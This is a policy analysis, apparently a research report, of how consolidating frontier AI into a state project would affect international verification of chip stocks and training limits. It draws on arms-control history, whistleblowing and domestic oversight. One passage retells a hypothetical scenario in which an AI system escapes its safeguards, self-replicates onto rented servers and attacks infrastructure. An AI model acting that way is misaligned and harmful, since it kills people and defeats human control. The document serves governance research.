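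A state project could make frontier AI easier or harder to inspect. It could move training from commercial data centers to separate campuses, where inspectors would see fewer companies' trade secrets. These campuses would resemble enrichment plants, which Coe and Vaynman consider easier to inspect than military bases because they are large, few and slow to produce anything dangerous. But a state project would probably also work more closely with the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments give protecting military secrets priority over protecting economic ones, so replacing commercial ties with military ones would make inspection harder overall.

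If a data center is on a separate campus, away from military bases, inspectors could count its chips without learning much about the country's forces. But if they examined the models, they might still learn how the army plans supplies, selects targets or breaks codes. A state project might therefore accept chip counts long before it accepted checks on workloads.

### Data centers on Army land

The United States has begun placing large data centers on military bases without creating a state project. In March 2026 the Army chose two companies for exclusive negotiations to build and operate commercial data centers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The investment firm Carlyle would use about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data center operator CyrusOne about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground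 in Utah. The companies would pay for the projects under 50-year leases, according to Bloomberg's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026).

The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Army will receive a dedicated share of the computing power for AI-driven weapons and decision-making systems in exchange for the land. 李 writes in *以土地换算力* ("Trading land for computing power") that the Army's long-term plan is for campuses that combine commercial computing, sensitive military data and their own power plants.

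The Army offered land at nine more bases in November, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Fort Hood in Texas. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, reports that proposals are due by January 18, 2027, and that the Army will reject any data center proposal that doesn't include a power plant. That requirement could keep some of the sites' electricity use out of public utilities' records.

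These sites will have private owners, but some of their chips will do military work alongside chips that serve ordinary customers. Coe and Vaynman warn about this kind of mixture. An inspector counting the commercial chips could learn how much computing the Army had reserved for weapons.

A site on military land can still be open to foreign inspectors. Two of the nine bases, Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas and Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky, hosted international inspectors while the Army destroyed its chemical weapons there. A Soviet team visited Dugway and Pine Bluff in December 1991 to look for signs of a biological weapons program. In each case, the United States wanted to prove that it was giving up weapons or had already done so. It may be less willing to admit inspectors to a data center that it is using to gain an advantage.

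The Pentagon has also discussed letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data, according to OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. Models already answer questions about classified material, but training on it could store intelligence in their weights. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* adds that the training would take place in accredited data centers and that company staff would need security clearances to see the data.

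Classified training data would make some checks on workloads much harder. If the data included surveillance reports, for example, the government could let a monitor repeat part of the job only on a cluster the government fully trusted. The effect would be limited if classified training was a short final stage, because the developer could do the general training at an open site and then move a copy of the resulting model to a secret site. If the developer mixed classified data into the main training run, the whole run would become secret.

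Private developers are already working on classified networks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) describes OpenAI's February agreement to deploy its models on the Pentagon's network. *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) reports similar deals in May with companies including Nvidia, Google and SpaceX. These deals cover the use of models and need not make the companies' main training sites secret. But the more classified work private developers take on, the less secrecy a state project would add.

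### Hidden locations, separate sites and exemptions

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al.), a report led by researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, accepts that militaries will not want a rival to know where all their chips are, and suggests several ways to monitor AI despite this.

The most ambitious proposal is to put military chips in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container's hardware at a shared facility, seal the container and fit it with devices that reveal tampering. The owner could then move it to a secret location, and the container would keep sending the monitor evidence about what the chips were doing. If the signal stopped, the agreement could require the owner to bring the container back for inspection.

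If each container had 500 chips, a military with 100,000 chips would need 200 containers. Repairs might be manageable. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about nine of a container's 500 chips would fail over four years, and the owner could leave them switched off. A broken pump or network switch would be more serious, because it could disable the whole container and force its return.

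Harack and colleagues call the idea of monitoring computing in hidden containers highly speculative. They point out that a monitor might locate the containers by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and checking when each container's sensors reacted. The owner could respond with shielding and less precise sensors. A simpler arrangement would allow only inference in hidden containers and keep all training in large data centers at known locations. A military could then hide the computing it needed in wartime while its rival monitored the training sites.

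Their more practical advice, which Scher and Thiergart share, is to keep AI data centers away from sensitive military sites. An inspector would learn little that is sensitive from walking past racks of chips, but might learn a lot from walking past a weapons laboratory. A state project could follow this advice more easily than a group of companies, since one authority would choose all the sites. The Army's leases do the opposite by putting data centers on bases for 50 years, which would be expensive to reverse. A fenced site with its own entrance at the edge of a base would be less of a problem than one in the middle.

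Harack and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could initially exempt a small number of sites or AI workloads from some checks. The limits could tighten over time, and other parties would learn something about a country's military use of AI from the number of exemptions it requested.

The number of chips an agreement could safely exempt depends on what it forbids. A thousand H100-equivalents could exceed the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues in 12 days, so even one small exempt site could violate the agreement. The same chips would need more than three years to reach a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Exempting a percentage of a country's chips would be much more dangerous. One percent of the American stock at the end of 2025 was about 145,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about eight days. An agreement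 should therefore set a fixed maximum number of exempt chips for the whole country and require them to be counted before they enter classified sites.

These proposals largely answer the secrecy objection for large training sites, as long as the government keeps military work out of those sites. They answer it less well for models trained on secret data, and they can't reveal a site the government never declared.

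### National security exclusions in existing law

Governments have so far written much broader exemptions for themselves. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. A system that also has civilian uses remains covered. Developers who put very capable general-purpose models on the European market must notify the European Commission, but a state project that kept its models for its own armed forces would not be putting them on the market.

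The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defense. It also lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security interests, although these must still respect international law. Neither the Act nor the convention limits how many chips or data centers can fall under these exclusions.

The AI Act's exclusion depends on purpose, so nationalizing a laboratory would not automatically exempt it. But a state project could shift more work to purposes that qualify. Neither law is a treaty for monitoring chips, so these exclusions don't prove that governments would demand similar ones in such a treaty, though negotiations are likely to start from them.

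The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, on all their peaceful nuclear activities. It exempts the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, which have volunteered some civilian facilities for inspection but keep their weapons programs outside the system. The United States and China are both in this group, so neither has been subject to compulsory nuclear inspections like those North Korea and Iraq accepted. A compute agreement between them would therefore require a kind of inspection that is new to both, though they have accepted international inspection of their chemical industries.

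Even countries without nuclear weapons can remove nuclear material from inspection to fuel military submarines. The standard IAEA agreement requires them to keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of this material, but not to reveal military secrets about its use. A compute agreement could treat military chips the same way. The monitor would know the number and type of exempt chips, but not what they computed. This would work best if the exempt stock were too small for a forbidden training run.

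### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no verification system and no inspections. According to Harack and colleagues, it lacks a verification system because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them, and because effective checks would have exposed trade secrets in the civilian biotechnology industry.

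The Soviet Union joined the convention and expanded its weapons program. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian biotechnology organization and did some medical work. Its institutes and factories also developed diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and one plant in Kazakhstan could have produced hundreds of tons of anthrax in wartime.

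In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the real cause but had no right to inspect the laboratory. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, they could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. They did not grasp the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program until 1989, when a senior scientist defected from Biopreparat, the agency that ran much of it.

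American and British teams visited several Biopreparat sites in 1991. The following year Russia, the United States and Britain agreed on visits to one another's non-military biological facilities, and Russian inspectors went to plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer. The three governments never settled the terms for visiting military sites. Russia's military biological laboratories stayed closed, and the process broke down in the mid-1990s.

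The Soviet government owned both the weapons program and the civilian industry that concealed it, so it could give a military institute a medical name and supply it through ordinary channels. A state AI project could similarly present a forbidden training run as health or climate research. Keeping the project civilian would make inspection less threatening to the state, but inspectors could learn very little from the civilian label unless they could check the work.

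As in Iraq, there was no private industry for comparison, so the case is weak evidence about the effects of ownership. It is better evidence that verifying a ban on military uses requires access to civilian sites. The visits in the 1990s also suggest that a state project would open its nominally civilian sites before its military ones. Russia let foreigners into institutes that had made weapons under civilian cover, but not into military laboratories.

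### Company secrets and security rules

Foreign inspectors would also face restrictions at a private AI company. Its code, chip layouts and model weights are worth billions of dollars to competitors, and it has to protect them from foreign spies. US export rules can also require a license before a foreign national sees controlled technology, even inside the United States. A Chinese inspector might therefore need the US government's permission to enter a commercial data center.

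Vaynman and Volpe report that West German officials feared in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial nuclear technology. Chemical companies later pressed for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets. In both cases, concerns about commercial secrecy narrowed the inspections but did not prevent them.

Foreign inspections are probably harder to arrange at a state project than at a private company, partly because governments can overrule companies. A legislature can require a company to admit inspectors, limit what the inspectors may copy, and compensate the company for any leak. With a state project, the government would have to impose inspections on itself, and the officials who feared espionage might also be the ones running the project. A leak could also do more harm, since a stolen military secret could help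 an enemy win a war rather than just costing a company money. Controlled visits that hide sensitive equipment could protect both kinds of secret, but a government is likely to want much stronger guarantees for its military.

But a government can also keep foreign inspectors out of a private site. The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility, including a private one, if the inspection may threaten national security. A president who regarded frontier AI as a strategic asset would probably want the same power in a compute agreement. Private ownership would then give a foreign monitor better access only at sites the government did not consider important to national security. If the government already kept inspectors out of a commercial data center at Fort Bliss, nationalizing it would not reduce their access.

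## Staff, public records and domestic oversight: what is lost or gained when companies give way to the state

Even without inspection rights, a monitor can learn a lot about private AI companies, because they raise money, apply for permits, hire and argue in public. A state project would do much less of this in public. It would also change what employees risk by talking, and which domestic authorities could check the work.

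### What outsiders learn without an inspection

| Evidence | What it shows about private developers | What a secret state project would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Securities filings | Spending, leases, sometimes chip numbers | Filings by private suppliers |
| Permits | Generators, cooling, floor plans | Little, if the site is exempt |
| Power contracts | Expected demand and start dates | Utility records, unless the site has its own plant |
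| Supplier statements | Orders for chips and equipment | Total sales, often without the buyer's name |
| Published research | Methods, scale, names of staff | Very little |
| Job moves | Which teams are growing, and where | Departures, but not destinations |
| Press leaks | Disputes, delays, unannounced plans | Fewer leaks, at greater risk to the source |
| Rivals' accusations | Suspected cheating by competitors | Accusations from abroad |

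Epoch AI uses the first few rows to estimate chip stocks, as it did for CoreWeave, and to find new data centers. A secret state project would make both harder. Government budgets would not make up for this, since the United States publishes its total intelligence spending but not how much of it goes to data centers.

A state project run as an open public utility could reverse most of the entries in the right-hand column. Its budget would be public, and citizens could request its records under freedom-of-information laws, which don't apply to private companies.

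Silence from researchers can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that this pointed to a secret weapons program. If leading AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing and changing jobs, foreign analysts would likely conclude that a state project had begun, but they would not learn from this how many chips it had.

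A single state project would have no domestic rivals. Competitors understand each other's technology and have a commercial reason to complain. OpenAI, for example, has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying the outputs of an OpenAI model. Forethought warns that a single project would leave fewer outsiders with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice.

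### How many people know and how loyal they are

With less public evidence, a monitor would rely more on people inside the project. In the three human layers that Baker and colleagues describe, whistleblowers report a violation deliberately, interviews may expose one by accident when employees' accounts conflict, and intelligence agencies recruit informants or intercept messages without the government's consent. All three depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are to the violator.

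Developing frontier AI has so far involved many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists leave out many others who might notice a hidden data center, such as builders, maintenance crews, guards, chip suppliers and procurement staff.

Suppose that *n* people know about a violation and each independently has the same small chance *p* of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The values of *p* below are invented.

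| People who know | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 63% |
| 200 | 63% | 18% |
| 50 | 22% | 5% |

A government can lower *n* by dividing the work so that few people understand the whole, and lower *p* through vetting and threats. In this example, cutting either to a fifth has nearly the same effect. A state project could do both. Moving from the top left of the table to 200 people at 0.1% would reduce the chance of a report from 99% to 18%.

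Compartments hide what a data center's chips compute better than they hide the building. An electrician may know nothing about training AI models but still recognize that a data center is missing from a list of declared sites. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees check the relevant parts of a declaration in private. Employees would also regularly visit an office secured by the monitor, and all visits would last the same amount of time so that a whistleblower would not stand out. A government could refuse to show its staff the list, but then the monitor would know that this check was missing.

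Automation could weaken these methods whether a company or the state owns the project, because AI systems may replace many of the researchers who could report a violation. Baker and colleagues expect people to keep working in leadership, construction and maintenance, so there would probably be more potential witnesses to a hidden site than to a hidden training run.

Secret agencies do produce whistleblowers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines well-known cases from 1978 to 2020. Government bodies were responsible for the wrongdoing in 43% of them, and 20% of the cases came from the intelligence field. At least 87% of the whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons. Scher and colleagues hope that people working on a secret AI training run would also blow the whistle, since they might fear the result.

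But between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers faced retaliation. Where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years. By comparison, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about four months. The sample also includes only people who spoke up and became famous for it, so we can't tell from it how many others kept quiet.

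*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the best ways to find covert projects, including a secret "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. It adds several other methods, some of which would work worse against a state than against a company:

- **Rewards.** The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. A government is unlikely to fine itself, so the money would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps an international fund. Asylum for the whistleblower's family might matter more.
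- **Interviews.** To prevent misconduct by inspectors, the researcher's home government might oversee the interview. In a state project, this would put the researcher's employer in the room.
- **Signed statements.** Five or more employees from different divisions would regularly attest that no forbidden research was under way. The paper expects a highly competent violator to get around this easily.
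- **Search warrants.** An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could authorize searches of buildings and computers. Companies would have to obey if domestic law gave the warrants force, but a government could order its own guards to keep the searchers out.

The paper also mentions sting operations and polygraphs, though scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

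### Prison sentences and a larger target

Private companies can also silence employees. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that leading AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers, and an employee who gives trade secrets to a foreign government may go to prison. Classification can bring harsher penalties. US law allows up to ten years in prison for giving defense secrets to someone not entitled to them, and in some cases life imprisonment or death for passing them to a foreign government. Unless an agreement changed the law, an employee who told foreign inspectors about a classified data center could be prosecuted for espionage.

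Employees of US intelligence agencies can take classified complaints to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends stronger protection for staff of a government AI project, perhaps covering anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would help domestic overseers, but a foreign monitor would hear about a complaint only if they passed it on.

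Governments can also watch their staff more closely than most companies do. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how the National Security Agency responded to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks by monitoring employees for unusual behavior and requiring two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks. But vetting staff for an AI project might exclude much of the available talent, since by one measure nearly half of top AI researchers come from China.

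A single project would also be a much more valuable target for foreign spies. According to AI Frontiers, the most capable espionage organizations have more than 1,000 staff and can run operations lasting years, and rivals would consider almost any effort against a US project justified. Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from but to attract more serious attacks.

These effects could cancel out. Suppose a foreign agency can try to recruit ten people. If it tries one person at each of ten companies and each attempt has a 30% chance of success, it has a 30% chance of getting an informant at any given company. If vetting cuts the chance to 5% per attempt at a state project, ten attempts there still give a 40% chance of at least one informant (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>). But one arrest could put the whole project on guard, and an informant whose compartment doesn't cover a hidden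 site might never hear about it.

Intelligence is also hard to use in public. To convince other governments that it has found a data center, an agency may have to reveal how it found it, which could expose an informant. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would rely on member states for most of its intelligence and require the monitoring body to protect their sources. This could work between rivals with strong spy services, but smaller countries would have to trust one of those rivals.

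### The Manhattan Project's secrets

The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers, but most of them did not know they were helping build an atomic bomb. The American public found out when the government announced the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Vice President Harry Truman did not receive a full briefing until after he became president that April. German intelligence never penetrated the project. A large workforce therefore does not guarantee that a secret will get out, even when whole towns depend on the project.

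The Soviet Union learned much more about the American bomb project. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, independently passed information about the bomb's design to Moscow, as did David Greenglass, a machinist there. George Koval, a Soviet military intelligence officer, worked at project sites in Tennessee and Ohio. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American plutonium design. American investigators identified Fuchs as a spy only that year, with the help of decrypted Soviet messages.

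For a foreign monitor, Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project is encouraging evidence that tight security can fail against a determined intelligence service. Germany's failure against the same project is just as relevant. Fuchs and Hall volunteered to help the Soviet Union, partly out of sympathy with communism, and it was then an American ally. A foreign monitor could not count on finding such people in an AI project.

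Rivals can also overestimate a secret program. American officials feared that Germany might be ahead in building an atomic bomb until late 1944, when a scientific intelligence mission found documents in Strasbourg showing that it was far behind. Overestimating a secret AI project could likewise lead to an unnecessary race, which is one reason a government with nothing to hide might want better monitoring.

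Satellites would now reveal the construction of a town like Los Alamos within weeks, and a spy can carry out more files on a small drive than Fuchs could have copied in years. But security services also have automated tools for spotting unusual copying. We can't tell from the historical record whether changes since the 1940s have done more to help outsiders uncover secret projects or to help states protect them.

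### Would state AI laws reach a federal project?

Three US states now regulate private frontier developers. Their laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and place most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California requires these large developers to publish a safety framework and gives frontier developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois followed in July 2026. It is the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), and the audits will start in 2028.

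A federal agency that trained its own models would almost certainly fall outside all three state laws. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply to a "person", which they define as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental group. California's law has no such definition, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that all three states exclude lawful federal activity from the risks they regulate. A project that sold nothing might not meet the revenue threshold either.

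The US Constitution is an even bigger obstacle, because states cannot regulate the federal government without clear permission from Congress. Congress has sometimes given that permission and could do so for AI. In 1992, for example, it allowed states to fine federal facilities, including nuclear weapons plants, for breaking hazardous-waste laws.

A private contractor running the project would still be a "person", so the laws might apply to it. But California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and the federal government could write the contract to create such a conflict.

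Losing these laws would matter more to a safety regulator than to a compute monitor, because none of them requires developers to report how many chips they have or where the chips are. California and Illinois protect employees who report serious dangers, but mainly those whose job is to manage safety risks, so a data center technician might not qualify. Developers can also redact published documents to protect national security. However, the laws create regular contact between companies and state officials, who could later ask for chip counts, and consolidation would remove that opportunity.

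### When the government inspects itself

A state project would leave domestic monitoring largely to other parts of the federal government. Nuclear weapons production shows what can go wrong. For decades the US Department of Energy and its predecessors ran the weapons plants and largely policed their environmental safety themselves. In June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the Rocky Flats plant near Denver. The contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Federal agencies did investigate another agency's secret site, but only after years of pollution, and prosecutors charged the contractor rather than the department.

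A government may also lose track of what its own agencies hold. President Nixon ordered the destruction of US toxin weapons in 1970, but Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) employees kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin. The agency found it in 1975, and a Senate committee made the case public that September. A president could similarly declare the country's AI chips in good faith, unaware that an agency had left some out. A private company might also leave chips out, but its government would have less reason to cover up the mistake.

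Supporters of a state project can reply that Congress, inspectors general and courts already oversee secret programs. These institutions have uncovered serious abuses, often with a long delay:

- **Congress.** Wartime officials told only a handful of its leaders about the atomic bomb, and Truman, then a senator investigating military waste, agreed to stop asking about one of the project's plants. Congress set up permanent intelligence committees in the 1970s. But the CIA began detaining and brutally interrogating terrorism suspects in 2002 and did not brief the full Senate committee until 2006. The committee published a summary of its own investigation in 2014.
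- **Inspectors general.** The CIA's inspector general criticized the same program in a secret report in 2004, two years after it began. Inspectors general are faster because they work inside agencies, but they are also easier to remove. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A judge later ruled this unlawful but did not reinstate them.
- **Courts.** A secret court approved the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records from 2006. In 2009 it found that the agency had repeatedly broken the court's rules, but it let the program continue. An ordinary appeals court ruled the collection illegal in 2015, after Snowden had revealed it. Without the leak, the people suing would have struggled to prove that the program affected them.

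This record suggests that domestic oversight would be more useful for correcting a long-running state project than for stopping a training run that takes a few months. It would be even weaker in China, where the Communist Party controls the legislature, the courts and the inspectors.

Domestic overseers also have no general duty to tell a foreign monitor what they find. Members of Congress are unusually free to do so, because the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the public record, but few members have done the same since. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how their government had secretly interpreted its surveillance powers, but he did not reveal the phone-records program,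 which the public learned about from Edward Snowden two years later.

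## Timing, bargaining and project designs that could keep the benefits of consolidation

A state project could cut off most of the evidence that private AI companies leave in public, but it could not erase what a monitor had already collected. A chip registry would therefore be much more useful if it were set up before the state project began.

### Registry first, then consolidation

Scher and colleagues sketch one way the United States and China could build up to a full agreement. Both would begin by tracking chips at home and making limited declarations. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on the location and capacity of each data center, and warn each other of major training runs. Binding limits would come later, after the two countries had tested ways to verify them. Scher and colleagues present this path as hypothetical and do not say where a state project might fit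 in. A government could consolidate after any of these steps, and the longer it waited, the more the monitor would already know.

If the state waits to take over AI companies until inspectors have checked a national chip registry, the monitor will already have a list of chips by serial number and building. The companies will have drawn up that list while their sellers, landlords and customers kept separate records. After the takeover, the monitor can compare the project's first declaration with the companies' last ones.

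Some chips could go missing during the handover, when they may change buildings. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would reduce this risk by requiring a government to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within its own borders, and by letting inspectors watch the move. It would also count a broken chip as a working one until the monitor certified its destruction, so a government could not explain a shortfall by saying that some chips had failed in transit.

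The new project might also stop reporting altogether, as Russia did under New START. The monitor would then lose track of new chips, but would still know how many there had been, and where, on a particular date.

### Secret project first, then negotiation

The monitor is in a much weaker position if a government takes over its country's AI companies before a registry exists. Outsiders then have to work from the companies' last filings. They can still track foreign suppliers' total sales and photograph large construction sites, but they can rarely match a purchase to a building.

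When negotiations begin, the government writes the first declaration itself, and inspectors have no independent count to check it against. Tracking new chips from the factory does not reveal what happened in the secret years.

In an example with invented error rates, a country has one million AI chips and acquires three million more over two years. The monitor knows the first million to within 2%, or 20,000 chips. With a registry from the start, it might know the number of new chips to within 0.5%, or 15,000. If the project bought them in secret, an estimate from suppliers' sales might be off by 10%, or 300,000. The government could then be hiding up to 35,000 chips with the early registry and up to 320,000 without it. If the secrecy lasted only six months and a registry covered the remaining 18 months, the figure would be about 106,000, so a late registry is still worth having.

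Some evidence from a secret period survives. Satellite companies keep old images, so analysts can later check when a building went up. A cooperative government could also open its records, as South Africa did for its nuclear program, though this helps only if the project kept them properly.

Doubt about hidden chips also shrinks as the chips wear out, since an AI chip typically lasts only a few years. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, if two-thirds of the hidden chips failed over three years, the remaining third could still train models that would have needed nine times the original stock at the start. The draft agreement restricts research on algorithms partly for this reason.

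### Models that already exist and equipment that doesn't

A secret project may also have already trained models that a later agreement would forbid, and a limit on new training would not affect them. If those models were dangerous to use, the agreement would also have to control inference, which needs far fewer chips. The monitor could not prove that the government had no spare copies, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

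Scher and Thiergart think one promising way to monitor how a model is used is to keep its weights in a few secure data centers and watch those closely. A single, well-guarded state project could probably do this more easily than half a dozen companies that sell access around the world. But the security has to be there from the beginning, and protection against the most capable states could take many years to build.

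Monitoring equipment also takes time to put in place. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that adding a secure monitoring processor to existing servers would take one to three years, and that introducing chips with stronger built-in security would take two to five years, including the time needed to replace older chips. Two governments that began negotiating in a crisis would have to rely mostly on inspectors and cameras, regardless of what they were willing to sign.

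A government could prepare for a later agreement even while its project was secret. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a centralized US project keep the option of abandoning the race, and that it include a team developing ways to verify an international agreement. The project could also give a foreign government a hash of its chip inventory every three months. If the project later opened its records, the foreign government could confirm that nobody had rewritten them since. The records might have been false from the start, so the hashes would catch only a government that decided to cheat later.

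### Promising a limit and keeping to it

A government that controls all its country's frontier AI work is well placed to promise other countries a limit. If private companies do the work, the government has to pass a law, defend it in court and catch the firms that break it, and other countries may doubt that it will manage all three. The head of a state project can cancel a training run with an order, and no domestic rival can overtake the project by ignoring the limit.

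Scher and Thiergart describe a future in which consolidation helps. In the late 2020s, AI systems can do much of the work of AI research, and the United States and China each merge their AI companies into a national project. Then one system escapes its safeguards, copies itself to rented servers and attacks critical infrastructure, killing hundreds of people before governments shut it down. Both countries would now prefer to stop, but each fears that the other will keep racing, so they agree to limit the size of new training runs and to verify the limit.

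They call this story plausible, but it is not their main prediction. In the story, fear makes the two governments want an agreement, and consolidation would mainly help them carry it out. The story does not explain how either side would check what the other had bought before the attack. Frightened governments might open sites they would otherwise keep closed, but this would not replace the missing purchase records.

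In another of their scenarios, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and China threatens war unless American development slows down. The resulting agreement applies mostly to the United States, and it might also give China access to older models. The American government would learn little about China from it and would accept it mainly to avoid a war. A state project would make the slowdown easier to carry out, but it might also have alarmed China into making the threat.

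Leaders of a state project who can order a training run stopped can also order it restarted. Repealing a law that limits private companies usually takes a public vote, and companies that have obeyed the law may object if a competitor gets an exemption. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make a similar point about domestic checks in Forethought's note on a single Western project. They argue that competition constrains several projects regardless of what their leaders want, but checks on a single project would be a matter of policy, so its leaders could more easily reverse them.

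To slow withdrawal, the draft agreement would require a government to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over its larger chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues admit that this would be hard to enforce, as North Korea showed when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions that followed. They mention stronger options, such as installing switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, or placing important data centers in third countries. A state project would make such switches easier to install, but a government that saw the project as a military asset would probably refuse them.

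### When cheating pays more

A government that consolidated to win a race would have its best engineers and most of its chips in one organization, so a secret attempt to break an agreement would take fewer resources and be more likely to succeed. Coe and Vaynman's condition for when cheating is no longer worthwhile can show how this changes the monitor's task. The values below are invented, and the gain from successful cheating is 30 in every row.

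| | Chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period | Cost of trying | Value of the agreement to the cheater | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | 0.20 | 1 | 10 | 37.5% |
| State project, same agreement | 0.25 | 0 | 10 | 67% |
| State project, more valuable agreement | 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 33% |

In the second row, cheating becomes only a little easier, but the monitor needs a much better chance of detecting it. In the third row, the agreement is worth more because each government trusts the other's project to stop when ordered, and the monitor's task is slightly easier than it was with private companies. If the project also raised the gain from cheating from 30 to 40, the monitor would need a 56% chance of detecting cheating.

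So consolidation could make an agreement more or less stable, depending on whether it adds more to the value of restraint or to the temptation to cheat. A government that consolidated after a frightening accident would probably be closer to the third row. One that consolidated to beat a rival would be closer to the second row, and less likely to give inspectors the access they needed.

### How China might respond to a single Western project

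Hadshar and Davidson ask whether merging Western frontier AI into one project would make the United States and China race harder. They assume that the size of the American lead matters most, because a country far ahead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken. Pooling Western chips might therefore reduce racing by first speeding up the United States and widening its lead. The United States could then use that lead to pause at the most dangerous stage.

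A state project might not give the United States a bigger lead over China or make it easier to pause. The project might be slow and bureaucratic, and having fewer competitors might reduce innovation. China might centralize in response, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan, or put more effort into stealing American models. If American leaders had justified the project as a way to beat China, they might find it politically harder to pause even with a bigger lead.

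Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the effect of centralization on racing is unclear. Their best guess is that racing would probably intensify, because China would speed up and try harder to steal models. They think centralization would probably be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they call this judgment very uncertain.

In December 2024, they listed ways they could be wrong, including that China might not have enough computing power to keep up. China's small output of AI chips makes this exception look fairly strong. But a chip shortage would not stop China from stealing models, and could give it more reason to.

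The note does not discuss foreign monitoring of chips, but its best guess implies that such monitoring would become harder. If China answered an American project with a secret one, both governments would be building up chips that the other had never counted, and any later negotiation would start with two incomplete records instead of one. To avoid this, the American government could offer China a mutual chip count before announcing the project, when the offer would be less likely to look like a trick to gain time.

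### Three designs compared

Governments could try to get the benefits of consolidation without the secrecy and the temptation to cheat. One option is to put chips under monitoring but leave them with their present owners, as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does. A government could also run a national project at civilian sites and cap its classified part, or several governments could run a project together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a detailed proposal for a joint project. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially any economically useful task more cheaply than people can.)

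| | Draft agreement | Civilian national project with a capped classified part | Joint international project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | Their present owners, public or private | The government | The project, with funding from its members |
| Where they are | Large sites stay put; small clusters move into monitored sites | A few civilian campuses and a separate classified site | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries |
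| Who may enter | International inspectors, with less access at sensitive sites | Foreign inspectors at the campuses, and at the gate of the classified site | Depends on the members' rules; all founders have kill switches |
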